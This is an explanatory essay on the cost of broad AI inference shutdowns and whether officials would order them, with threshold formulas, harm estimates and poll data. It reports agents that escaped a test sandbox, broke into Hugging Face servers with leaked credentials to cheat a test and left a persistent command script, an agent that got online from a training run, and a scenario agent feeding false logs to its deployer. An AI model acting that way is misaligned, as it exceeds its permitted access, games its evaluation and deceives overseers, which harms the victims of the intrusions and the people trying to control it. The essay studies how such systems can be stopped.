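# The economic cost of broad AI inference shutdowns and officials' willingness to order them

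## What a broad shutdown of AI inference would switch off

Inference is the use of a trained AI model to answer requests or take actions. A broad shutdown is an order that stops inference for many models, many customers or whole data centers at once, including many unconnected to the problem that prompted it. Officials might want one if they suspected that a model had gone rogue, meaning it was outside the control of its developer and operator and pursuing goals they never intended. The same computers also serve businesses, hospitals and government offices, so the order would do damage whether or not the suspicion was right. Some people who study such shutdowns expect fear of this damage to delay or prevent an order. Others expect officials to act regardless, and still others think narrower measures would make the choice unnecessary.

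Shutting down AI inference became a practical question in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards off and the models confined to isolated computers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model escaped on July 8 through a flaw in an internal server for software packages. They found login credentials exposed online and used them between July 11 and 13 to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, described more than 17,000 recorded events and an attack by an unidentified model. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company linked its models to the breach a day later. On July 25 it stopped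 all training and inference of the research model. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and members of Congress introduced shutdown bills.

Whether this was a "loss of control" depends on the definition. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), thought the agent had simply done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. The research organization RAND uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition,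 in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July incident fits RAND's definition better because OpenAI regained control at little cost. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on customer data or on the availability of its products, so in the best-known case of stopping a misbehaving model, the shutdown cost outsiders almost nothing.

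### Why limits on training come too late

Training is the long computation that produces a model's weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model. Most rules about computing power apply to training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared these regimes with the emerging British one and found that none of them addresses inference.

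A training limit can keep a dangerous model from being created, but it does nothing about one that already exists. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) therefore argue in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments facing such a model would have to restrict inference. Developers can also get around a training limit by training a smaller model and letting it compute longer on each question. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might need only 10²⁴ in a design that relies more on inference.

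Inference is also harder to find than training. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that serving a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could train it. Most proposals for building controls into hardware target training. Monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by their computational signatures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that these signatures may converge.

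Training and inference already overlap in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, because the model runs and acts while it learns. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from inside a training run (Stan 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An order that covered only the models serving customers would not have applied to that agent.

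### From a customer's software to the chips

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft discharge letters. Its records software sends the notes over the internet to the model provider's interface, the address other companies' programs use to reach the model, along with a key that identifies the hospital's account. The provider's login system checks the key. Routing software then picks a machine that already holds a copy of the model's weights in memory, and the AI chips in that machine compute the answer piece by piece, usually while also processing other customers' requests. The answer returns to the hospital's records software by the same route.

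The hospital may have no contract with the company that trained the model. Ansari stresses that the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the user who queries it are usually different parties, and the data center often belongs to a fourth. Large models also run in data centers around the world, whose designers try to avoid single points of failure. Stan notes, citing Bloomberg, that a company may not control all of those sites.

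Very little in this chain serves only one model. The chips share power, cooling and network links with everything else in the building. In a general-purpose data center, the neighboring machines may run websites, databases and government systems that have nothing to do with AI. A single login system can admit users to services in many places, so switching it off locks people out of machines elsewhere that still work.

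Agents carry out tasks by issuing one command after another. The model runs on AI chips, but its commands run on an ordinary computer somewhere else. Stopping the chips stops new commands, but not the programs that earlier commands started. In July, OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for instructions. With the model off, a script like that gets no new instructions, but it keeps running until someone finds and deletes it.

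### Six steps, from watching to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping a model as a ladder of six steps, ending with the least precise and most costly. The steps and the actors in the table are theirs. The last column follows from what each step disconnects. (A colocation operator rents out space where several companies keep their own machines. Transit providers carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges are the sites where networks meet.)

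| Step | Who acts | Which uninvolved users lose service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | None |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | Anyone who shares the account, key or connection |
| 3. Model-level shutdown | Developer | Every other customer of that model |
| 4. Facility-level shutdown | Data center operator | Everyone whose services run in the building, whether or not they use AI |
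| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | The same people, plus others whose traffic uses the severed links |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator, government | The building's users once backup power runs out, and possibly homes and businesses nearby |

The number of people affected does not rise evenly from step to step. Shutting down one model is a targeted measure because other models keep running, but if the model is popular, customers everywhere would lose it at once. Closing a single data center looks more drastic but might hurt fewer people, if the provider can send their requests to another site. When OpenAI halted its research model on July 25, customers did not notice this model-level shutdown because only a few staff used the model. They would notice if a company halted the model behind its main product.

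Small measures also affect unrelated work. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, and responders withdrew it from new workloads in early July. On July 20, they at first blocked outbound network access for every workload in that research environment, including experiments that had no part in the intrusion.

Each kind of measure also has a narrow and a broad version. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Some commercial tools allow even narrower shutdowns. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets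 an operator halt a single request, session or agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account.

Officials would order a broad shutdown mostly because they lack the information to order a narrower one. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would need to know before giving an order: where the incident originates, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. If officials can only narrow the location to four data centers, an order that is sure to reach the model has to cover all four.

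Companies carry out the first four steps, and officials step in mainly when a company will not or cannot act. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force a shutdown in the United States is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is a weak fallback because data centers have their own backup supply. Unless the utility can isolate the data center's line, cutting the power would also black out the neighbors while the data center kept running on backup.

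The scenario behind that analysis involves a moderately capable agent running on leased machines in a colocation building. Over several weeks, the agent has gained access to a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while supplying false logs to the firm that deployed it. The scenario is deliberately less severe than a civilizational emergency, in which legal and organizational obstacles might quickly disappear. Cost could plausibly matter most in a case like this, because the danger is serious but limited and the building's other tenants are bystanders.

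Some proposals go well beyond cutting power to one building. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons as subjects for further research on stopping a model that had spread across personal computers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes a class of measures for preventing an existential outcome even if they cause catastrophic collateral damage, and warns that losing power infrastructure could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND whom Hall interviewed for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible.

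### Cost, evidence and means

Officials may order a shutdown late because they fear what it would cost, lack evidence that the suspicion is right, or lack the legal authority or technical tools to carry it out. Only the first reason is deterrence by cost, and it applies if they would have ordered the shutdown sooner had it been free.

Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorize an emergency shutdown if they know it will cause manageable harm. This is a reasonable argument for investing in backup systems, but it isn't based on any observed decision. Vermeer similarly told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the competitive and operational costs of shutting down a system discourage its use.

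The delays on record in 2026 look different. On June 27, eleven days before the agents reached the internet through the rebuilt package server, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Stopping one internal test would have cost little, so it is more likely that they did not understand what they were seeing, either because they lacked evidence or because they misread it.

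On September 20, the problem was the means of stopping the training run. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI later paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. That was far more expensive than ending one run, so it is hard to believe that expense explains the delay.

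The rules OpenAI adopted after July address both problems. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is a false positive. It is also building tools that can halt whole categories of tests at once.

Government officials have faced the choice only in simulation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first confronted a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The players wanted attribution first, because the responses they preferred for different culprits were incompatible. They also wanted a plan and the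 ability to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither. An exercise like this is poorly suited to revealing fear of cost, though, because the players don't have to answer for real consequences such as a closed hospital.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Even officials willing to bear the economic cost might therefore act too late.

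Outside such clear cases, it is hard to tell whether cost or weak evidence delayed a shutdown, because officials need more evidence when a mistaken shutdown would do more damage. An engineer can stop a test on a hunch, but a governor asked by advisers to close a data center that runs hospital records will want much stronger evidence, and the delay will look to outsiders like a shortage of evidence. Officials who say they delayed because they were not yet sure may therefore also have been deterred by the cost.

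## The case that economic dependence would delay an order

Dependence can keep a system running even when the people in charge have a working switch. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, made this argument in *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post he wrote after officials at the British Foreign Office asked him that question. He describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug. Five are abilities: gaining power too quickly for anyone to react, gaining it too quietly for anyone to notice, surviving the loss of some of its parts, defending itself, and spreading. The sixth, dependence, requires only that the system be useful enough that some or all of us benefit from its continued operation despite the harm.

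Sourbut compares such systems to organizations that people call too big to fail. Removing one damages other things of value, which weakens the case for removal. It also gives the people who care about those things a reason to resist, and their resistance can block a shutdown that would be worthwhile overall. A hospital group that would lose its records software needs only to win an exemption for its own data center, without showing that the shutdown is a mistake for the country, and hundreds of other customers can ask for the same. Sourbut expects agreement to be harder when the danger is ambiguous, and notes that people struggle to agree even about climate risk, which is relatively clear. He expected dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other properties, and thought that emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic reliance on them.

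Shutting down an AI system can become harder the longer an organization relies on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off and still find it hard to do, because it no longer has a workable alternative. If a hospital's clerks have not written a discharge letter in three years, the old procedure may still be written down, but the clerks will be out of practice. This outcome isn't inevitable, because maintained and tested fallbacks lower the cost of an interruption. However, a business that has never had an outage has little reason to pay for a fallback.

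### Companies may hesitate before officials do

Officials learn about a misbehaving model largely from the company that runs it, so a company's reluctance to act can delay them too. Nearly three years before the Hugging Face breach, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more customers adopted them, and for more sensitive work. The title of their paper, *Deployment corrections*, refers to the steps a developer can take after releasing a model, from blocking one user to withdrawing the model altogether. Companies had made quick withdrawals before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it.

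Withdrawing a model breaks customers' applications, and some of those customers will switch permanently to a competitor. Contracts may promise a minimum level of service, which pressures the company to restore a dangerous model. A less cautious rival may keep selling a model with the same flaw. Companies also have a non-commercial reason to hesitate, because in some industries a sudden withdrawal could lead to deaths.

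A company also weighs different costs from those a government should consider. When customers switch to a rival, the company loses their business, but the economy does not, since they still get their service. If the model causes a catastrophe, most of the damage falls on people outside the company, and the company cannot pay out more than it owns. Both differences give a company reason to demand stronger evidence before a shutdown than the public interest requires.

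This is weak evidence about behavior. The Tay and Galactica cases suggest that companies act quickly when a withdrawal costs little, but they don't show what companies do when it costs a lot. OpenAI's halt of its research model in July 2026 also cost little.

### The political risk of acting

An official who orders a broad shutdown causes a certain and immediate loss, and everyone knows whom to blame for it. The harm the order averts is uncertain, and nobody sees it if the order works. Suppose a governor closes four data centers on advice that a rogue model is running in one of them. If the advice was wrong, the only results are canceled operations and lost business. If it was right, the model stops, but critics can say that nothing would have happened anyway. A governor who waits looks prudent if the advice was wrong, and otherwise can at least share the blame with the company that built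 the model and the advisers who weren't sure.

This argument rests on incentives and has little direct evidence behind it. The closest support in writing on AI is also theoretical. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a 2025 analysis using a method from safety engineering, describes people who recognize that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to do it. Their organization may need the revenue, essential services may need the system, or powerful investors may resist. People who have staked money and reputation on an AI project may also find it hard to admit that it has a problem serious enough to require a shutdown.

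Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the related forecast that the most visible drawbacks of long-term restrictions on AI development will grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. He thinks the risks of continuing development would probably still outweigh them. He would therefore ideally let people keep using existing models, partly to make the restrictions more politically acceptable. A broad inference shutdown would lack this advantage because it would take away the services his plan preserves.

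### The action threshold

How sure should officials be before they act? The answer depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the suspicion is right.
- *L* is the loss if the suspicion is right and nobody acts.
- *r* is the share of that loss that a shutdown would avert if officials ordered it now.
- *C* is the cost of the shutdown, which society pays whether or not the suspicion is right.

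If officials do nothing, the expected loss is *pL*. If they act now, they pay *C* and can still expect to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, because the shutdown averts only part of the harm. Acting is better than doing nothing when *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the loss is $10 trillion, the share averted is 0.5 and the shutdown costs $100 billion. The threshold is then $100 billion divided by $5 trillion, or 2%. Officials who believed the suspicion had a 10% chance of being right should prefer a shutdown to doing nothing, even though the suspicion would probably be wrong.

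Dependence raises *C*. If the same shutdown cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 20%, and a 10% suspicion would no longer justify it. Sourbut's other properties affect the rest of the formula. A system that gains power unnoticed keeps *p* low, and one that spreads or has backups reduces *r*.

The formula can represent the political argument as a weight on the cost of a shutdown. Suppose a governor counts each dollar of that cost five times as heavily as a dollar of averted harm, because voters will see only the cost. The governor's personal threshold is then 10% instead of 2%. Below 2%, the cost rightly deters the governor. Between 2% and 10%, the governor holds back from a shutdown that would leave the public better off, which is the delay that people who worry about dependence have in mind.

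### When waiting for certainty is better

Officials can also investigate for a day and then decide. Suppose the investigation is sure to settle the question. If the suspicion is wrong, they never pay for a shutdown. If it is right, they still pay *C*, but by then the shutdown averts a smaller share of the harm, *r*′. Compared with doing nothing, acting now is worth *prL* − *C*, and waiting is worth *p*(*r*′*L* − *C*). Waiting is therefore better when:

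(1 − *p*)*C* > *pL*(*r* − *r*′)

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a shutdown over a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra harm from acting a day late.

In the example, with *p* at 10%, acting now is worth 10% of $5 trillion, minus the $100 billion cost, or $400 billion. If a day's delay reduces the share averted from 0.5 to 0.45, waiting is worth $440 billion, so waiting is better. If the share falls to 0.3, waiting is worth only $290 billion, $110 billion less than acting now. The two options are worth the same if the share falls by 0.09. A day's delay can therefore be reasonable or very costly depending on how fast the share falls, which officials may not know during an incident.

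The harm from delaying a shutdown depends largely on whether the model can leave the machines it is running on. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward while an AI system remains inside data centers, and much more difficult once it has spread to other hardware such as personal computers. The share of harm that officials can avert may therefore drop suddenly rather than gradually. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can move that much data in a little over two hours, so a model with a route to the outside could copy itself elsewhere before officials meet a second time. He also notes that nobody knows how to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. But if a model has no access to its own weights and can affect only a few systems, a day's delay might do very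 little harm.

The assumption that one day's investigation will settle the question is also optimistic. The players in RAND's simulation wanted to find out first who was behind the attack, which could take much longer. Suppose the investigation has only an even chance of success, and officials will order the shutdown anyway if they are still unsure that evening. The expected saving in the slow case halves, from $90 billion to $45 billion, while the delay still costs $50 billion, so acting now becomes slightly better.

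A series of reasonable delays can also add up to a bad one. Investigators might promise an answer by evening, fail to deliver it, and repeat the promise each morning. Each day, the share of harm that a shutdown would avert falls by another 0.05. If officials believe the promise, waiting passes the test every time, because the expected saving of $90 billion exceeds the expected harm of $50 billion. After eight days, the share is down to 0.1 and the action threshold has risen to 10%, so evidence that was five times stronger than necessary on the first day no longer justifies a shutdown.

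Barnett warns that something similar could happen over years. He sees no clear points of no return in AI development and advises governments to act early because clearer signals may arrive too late.

One remedy is to limit the wait in advance, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts does. Axios reported that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that has decided beforehand who may act. When a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. The security team finishes its analysis by five, and the team's leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. Such rules are easiest to accept when a false alarm does little damage, so a government would find it much harder to let an alarm close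 every data center in a region.

### How large is the harm?

*L* may be the hardest quantity to estimate. For their *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They judged 12 of these concrete enough to estimate the harm in dollars, taking some figures from existing estimates for similar events and roughly calculating others themselves.

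| Scenario | Basis for the estimate | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| An AI steals from financial systems | The "billions of dollars" mentioned in the scenario | $3 billion |
| An email assistant makes its users anxious and distrustful | Medical costs for 2.74 million more US adults with anxiety disorders | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI systems running the power grid impose blackouts | 5–15% of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion |
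| Military AI sets off clashes between the US and China | Forecasts of the effects of a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| A security AI locks administrators out of US infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI's help | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| Humanity shuts down a runaway automated economy | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
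| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity, at $50,000 per life | $120 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth, averaged with an older estimate at $50,000 per life | $543.5 trillion |

The $10 trillion in the worked example lies within this range, but that doesn't make it reliable, because the choice of analogy determines most of these figures. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output, and the same percentage of US output is $25.4 trillion. The calculation based on Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion. The estimate for the infrastructure lockout is the average of these two figures, which differ by a factor of about twenty. Hurricanes may also be the wrong comparison, since they destroy buildings and a lockout does not. The figure for the lethal virus depends just as heavily on the value assigned to a life. At $500,000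 per life instead of $50,000, it would be $1.2 quadrillion, more than twice the figure in the table for human extinction.

Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a stand-in for how severe and persistent each scenario would be, and plotted the figures on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100 to sort the scenarios into categories. A tenfold error moves a scenario by only about seven points on that scale, but in the threshold formula it turns 2% into 0.2% or 20%. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be a perfect proxy, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is or how much of each loss a shutdown would avert. The figures are good enough to show that the scenarios differ enormously in scale, but an official could not responsibly put one into the formula and act on the result.

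The $16.7 trillion figure is unusual because it is the cost of a shutdown, so it belongs in the formula as *C*. It is based on a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which humanity decides how to physically stop a network of automated companies. Even in the best case, an orchestrated shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost at 15% of current world output, the share lost between 1929 and 1932, and called the estimate conservative. It is larger than every other harm in the table except the lethal virus and extinction. If the alternative were a harm on the scale of COVID-19, a shutdown that expensive would not be worth ordering even if officials were certain of the harm. If the alternative were the lethal virus, and the shutdown averted half the harm, the threshold would be about 28%. These numbers show how far dependence could go in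 principle, but they apply to shutting down an economy that machines already run, which is very different from closing a few data centers for a week.

### Extinction and false alarms

People who think a rogue model could end humanity may object that the cost of a shutdown hardly matters. If *L* is $543.5 trillion and the example's other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,700. For a shutdown that cost $1 trillion, it would still be only about 0.4%. Anyone who also counts the loss of future generations would get a lower threshold. On this view, officials should act on the slightest credible suspicion, and economic dependence does not justify delay.

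The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason not to insist on proof. But such a low threshold becomes unworkable if weak alarms are common. Suppose monitoring systems raise one alarm a week, and each has one chance in 1,000 of being right. Every alarm passes the threshold, so officials order 52 shutdowns a year at a total cost of $5.2 trillion. On average, it would take about 19 years for one of these shutdowns to stop a rogue model. Long before then, customers would have won exemptions and data center operators would have started treating the orders as drills.

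O'Brien and colleagues describe the same problem among a company's monitoring staff, who can come to assume that an alert is false because so many others were. When people doubt a government's shutdown order and only partly obey it, the shutdown averts less harm. If the share of harm averted fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the threshold would rise to about 0.4%, and the weekly alarms would no longer pass it. Stix and colleagues add that false alarms could make people skeptical about loss of control in general. They attribute part of this risk to the lack of an agreed definition of the term.

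Probabilities this small are also nearly impossible to estimate. An alarm with one chance in 1,000 of being right passes the threshold and an alarm with one chance in 10,000 does not, but nobody has seen enough rogue models to tell the two alarms apart. A shutdown also carries remote risks, since it can disable AI systems that are protecting a power grid from attack. Officials who act on one remote risk need to consider the others, and a shutdown may then no longer be clearly the better choice.

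A low threshold is easier to accept if it applies only to mild measures. O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the alert, with a low threshold for measures such as filtering a model's output and a high one for a shutdown, though they warn that setting the threshold too high could also be catastrophic. The formula supports this approach because each measure's threshold depends on its cost. In the $10 trillion example, a $1 billion measure that averted the same share of the harm as the broad shutdown would be worth taking at a probability of 0.02%, a hundredth of the shutdown's threshold.

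## The case that officials would act despite the cost

Officials may have less reason to hesitate than the case for delay suggests. People can postpone much of what they do with AI for a few days, or do it another way. Officials risk blame for ignoring a warning as well as for ordering a shutdown, and a visible attack could quickly shift public opinion toward a shutdown. Where people have been slow to stop a model, a lack of evidence or authority may explain the delay better than cost does.

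Only the argument about evidence and authority rests on published accounts of real delays. The other three are reconstructions and don't come from a named author. Colgan and colleagues come close to making the argument about visible attacks when they suggest that legal and organizational obstacles might quickly disappear in a civilizational emergency.

### Work that can wait

A shutdown costs less than the value of the services it interrupts, because people catch up on some of the work later. A programmer whose coding agent stops can review old code until it returns, and a hospital clerk can write the urgent discharge letters by hand and leave the rest for later. Suppose the shutdown in the earlier example interrupts services worth $100 billion. If people can postpone 60% of that work, and catching up costs a fifth of its value in overtime, the shutdown costs $40 billion in lost work plus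 $12 billion in overtime, or $52 billion in total. This lowers the action threshold from 2% to about 1%.

The 60% figure is invented, and the true share will be lower in a hospital than in a software company. Some work, such as blocking a fraudulent payment, is worthless if it comes late. The argument is also much weaker if the order closes a general-purpose data center, because the clerk may then lose the patient records as well as the AI model that summarizes them.

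Officials may also struggle to keep a shutdown short. They can promise to restore services within a week, but they can do so safely only if they know by then that the model is gone, and Barnett notes that nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. Once the services are off, turning them back on becomes the decision that could ruin an official's career. Officials who foresee this will expect a longer and more expensive shutdown than their advisers propose.

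### Investment and services

Some of the fear concerns the whole economy. In September 2026, a reader asked the commentator Matthew Yglesias whether an AI slowdown would burst the AI bubble and tank the economy, and whether political incentives would therefore keep the United States racing ahead. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. Electricians who aren't wiring data centers can wire apartment buildings, and investors can put their money elsewhere. He objected that people hold the rest of the economy fixed when they subtract data center construction, which makes up a very large share of recent growth, and conclude that growth would otherwise have been much lower.

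This is a good argument about a fall in investment, although the adjustment takes time and some people would lose jobs or savings. It doesn't apply to a broad inference shutdown, which deliberately idles resources. The chips in a closed data center can't be used for anything else while the order lasts, and an available electrician can't replace the software a hospital lost that morning. Losing one service can also hold up staff and equipment that depend on it.

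The cost may therefore be hardest to avoid in a shutdown that lasts several weeks. Postponing work helps only for the first few days, and businesses need some months to find other tools and retrain their staff.

Yglesias's argument does apply to one possible fear among officials, that closing data centers would scare investors and halt construction. The damage from that would be smaller than simple subtraction suggests. However, he also thinks this faulty subtraction led the Trump administration to side so strongly with the AI industry. If he is right, an exaggerated estimate of economic cost has already shaped policy. Officials respond to the cost they expect, so they will be emboldened by the economy's resilience only if they believe in it.

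### Blame for doing nothing

A governor who waits to order a shutdown can share the blame with advisers only if their warnings were vague. If they warned in writing that a rogue model might be running in four named data centers, investigators will find the memo, and the delay will look like the governor's own decision.

The threshold formula can also include this fear of blame. In the earlier example, giving the cost of a shutdown five times its proper weight raised the governor's threshold to 10%. If fear of blame leads the governor to give the harm a shutdown would avert five times its proper weight too, the two distortions cancel and the threshold returns to 2%. If that harm gets ten times its proper weight, the threshold drops to 1%, and the governor will order some shutdowns that leave the public worse off.

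Voters appear to hold the government responsible. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties.

Before a disaster, though, an official can defy this opinion fairly safely, because few voters treat AI as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of President Trump's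 handling of AI, but he has resisted a slowdown because he worries that China would gain an advantage.

### Support for a pause

Several other 2026 polls covered stopping or slowing AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey taken after the summer's warnings about rogue agents. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams reported on a survey by the polling firm Data for Progress about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator set safety rules, and would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*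 (2026) includes the question closest to a shutdown.

| Pollster | Reported by | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Labow | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | Released September 30; adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
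| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | Same survey | Which of four options for AI companies comes closest to your view? | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated |
| Politico | Landymore | September; over 2,000 adults | Is AI now so advanced that development should pause? | 48% agreed |
| Data for Progress | Common Dreams | September; over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support the Sanders–Casar proposal? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
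| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | June 10–11; 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed "off switch"? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |

The table paraphrases every question except the last, which closely follows the statement in the AI Policy Institute's detailed results (2026): "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems."

Support for a halt depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. It was 30% when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown and 68% when Data for Progress asked about a single bill. In one AI Policy Institute survey, a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards 66% to 21%. In an emergency, the company or its customers would probably suggest something milder than a broad shutdown, and many people who favor an off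 switch might prefer that.

A pause in development also takes nothing away from people who use AI today, because existing models keep running. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one in four adults use chatbots every day, while majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Someone can easily belong to both groups. Even survey questions that mention a sacrifice tend to mention one that falls on other people, so respondents could agree without expecting to lose anything. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, and 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation.

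Answers can change when respondents would have to pay. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico question about building a data center nearby. Support was 37% when the question named no cost, 23% if energy bills would rise by $5 a month, and 12% if the increase were $50. The personal cost turned people against the AI industry in that case, but in a shutdown it could turn them against the government.

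The off-switch question didn't mention any cost, who could use the switch, or what would stop working. Agreement ranged from 74% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 94% among those 65 and older. Younger people may have more to lose because they use AI more, but they were also less worried about AI in general. A better poll would ask people whether they would go a week without any of the AI services they use if the government thought there was a 10% chance that a rogue model was loose. Pollsters could ask a second group the same question without mentioning the lost services, and the difference between the two groups' answers would show how much that loss mattered.

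### After a visible attack

If an AI agent blacked out a city and its developer confirmed the cause, officials would no longer need to explain why the danger was real, and few voters would object to a week without chatbots. A governor who had thought a shutdown too costly the day before might now worry about being the last to order one.

The summer of 2026 offers only weak evidence of how fast public opinion on AI can change. Between March and September, the public learned of the Hugging Face breach and of similar intrusions by other companies' models. Quinnipiac University found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed over that period and was 53% in September. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern, and members of Congress introduced shutdown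 bills soon after the breach. The breach disrupted few people's lives, so a blackout could change opinion much more.

People may also see an attack without knowing that a rogue model caused it. Hugging Face disclosed a breach four days before OpenAI linked its own models to it. Officials might want to know what caused an attack before acting, as the players in RAND's simulation did. The public might suspect people first. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Anger at a foreign government or a criminal gang wouldn't help an official who wanted to close American data centers.

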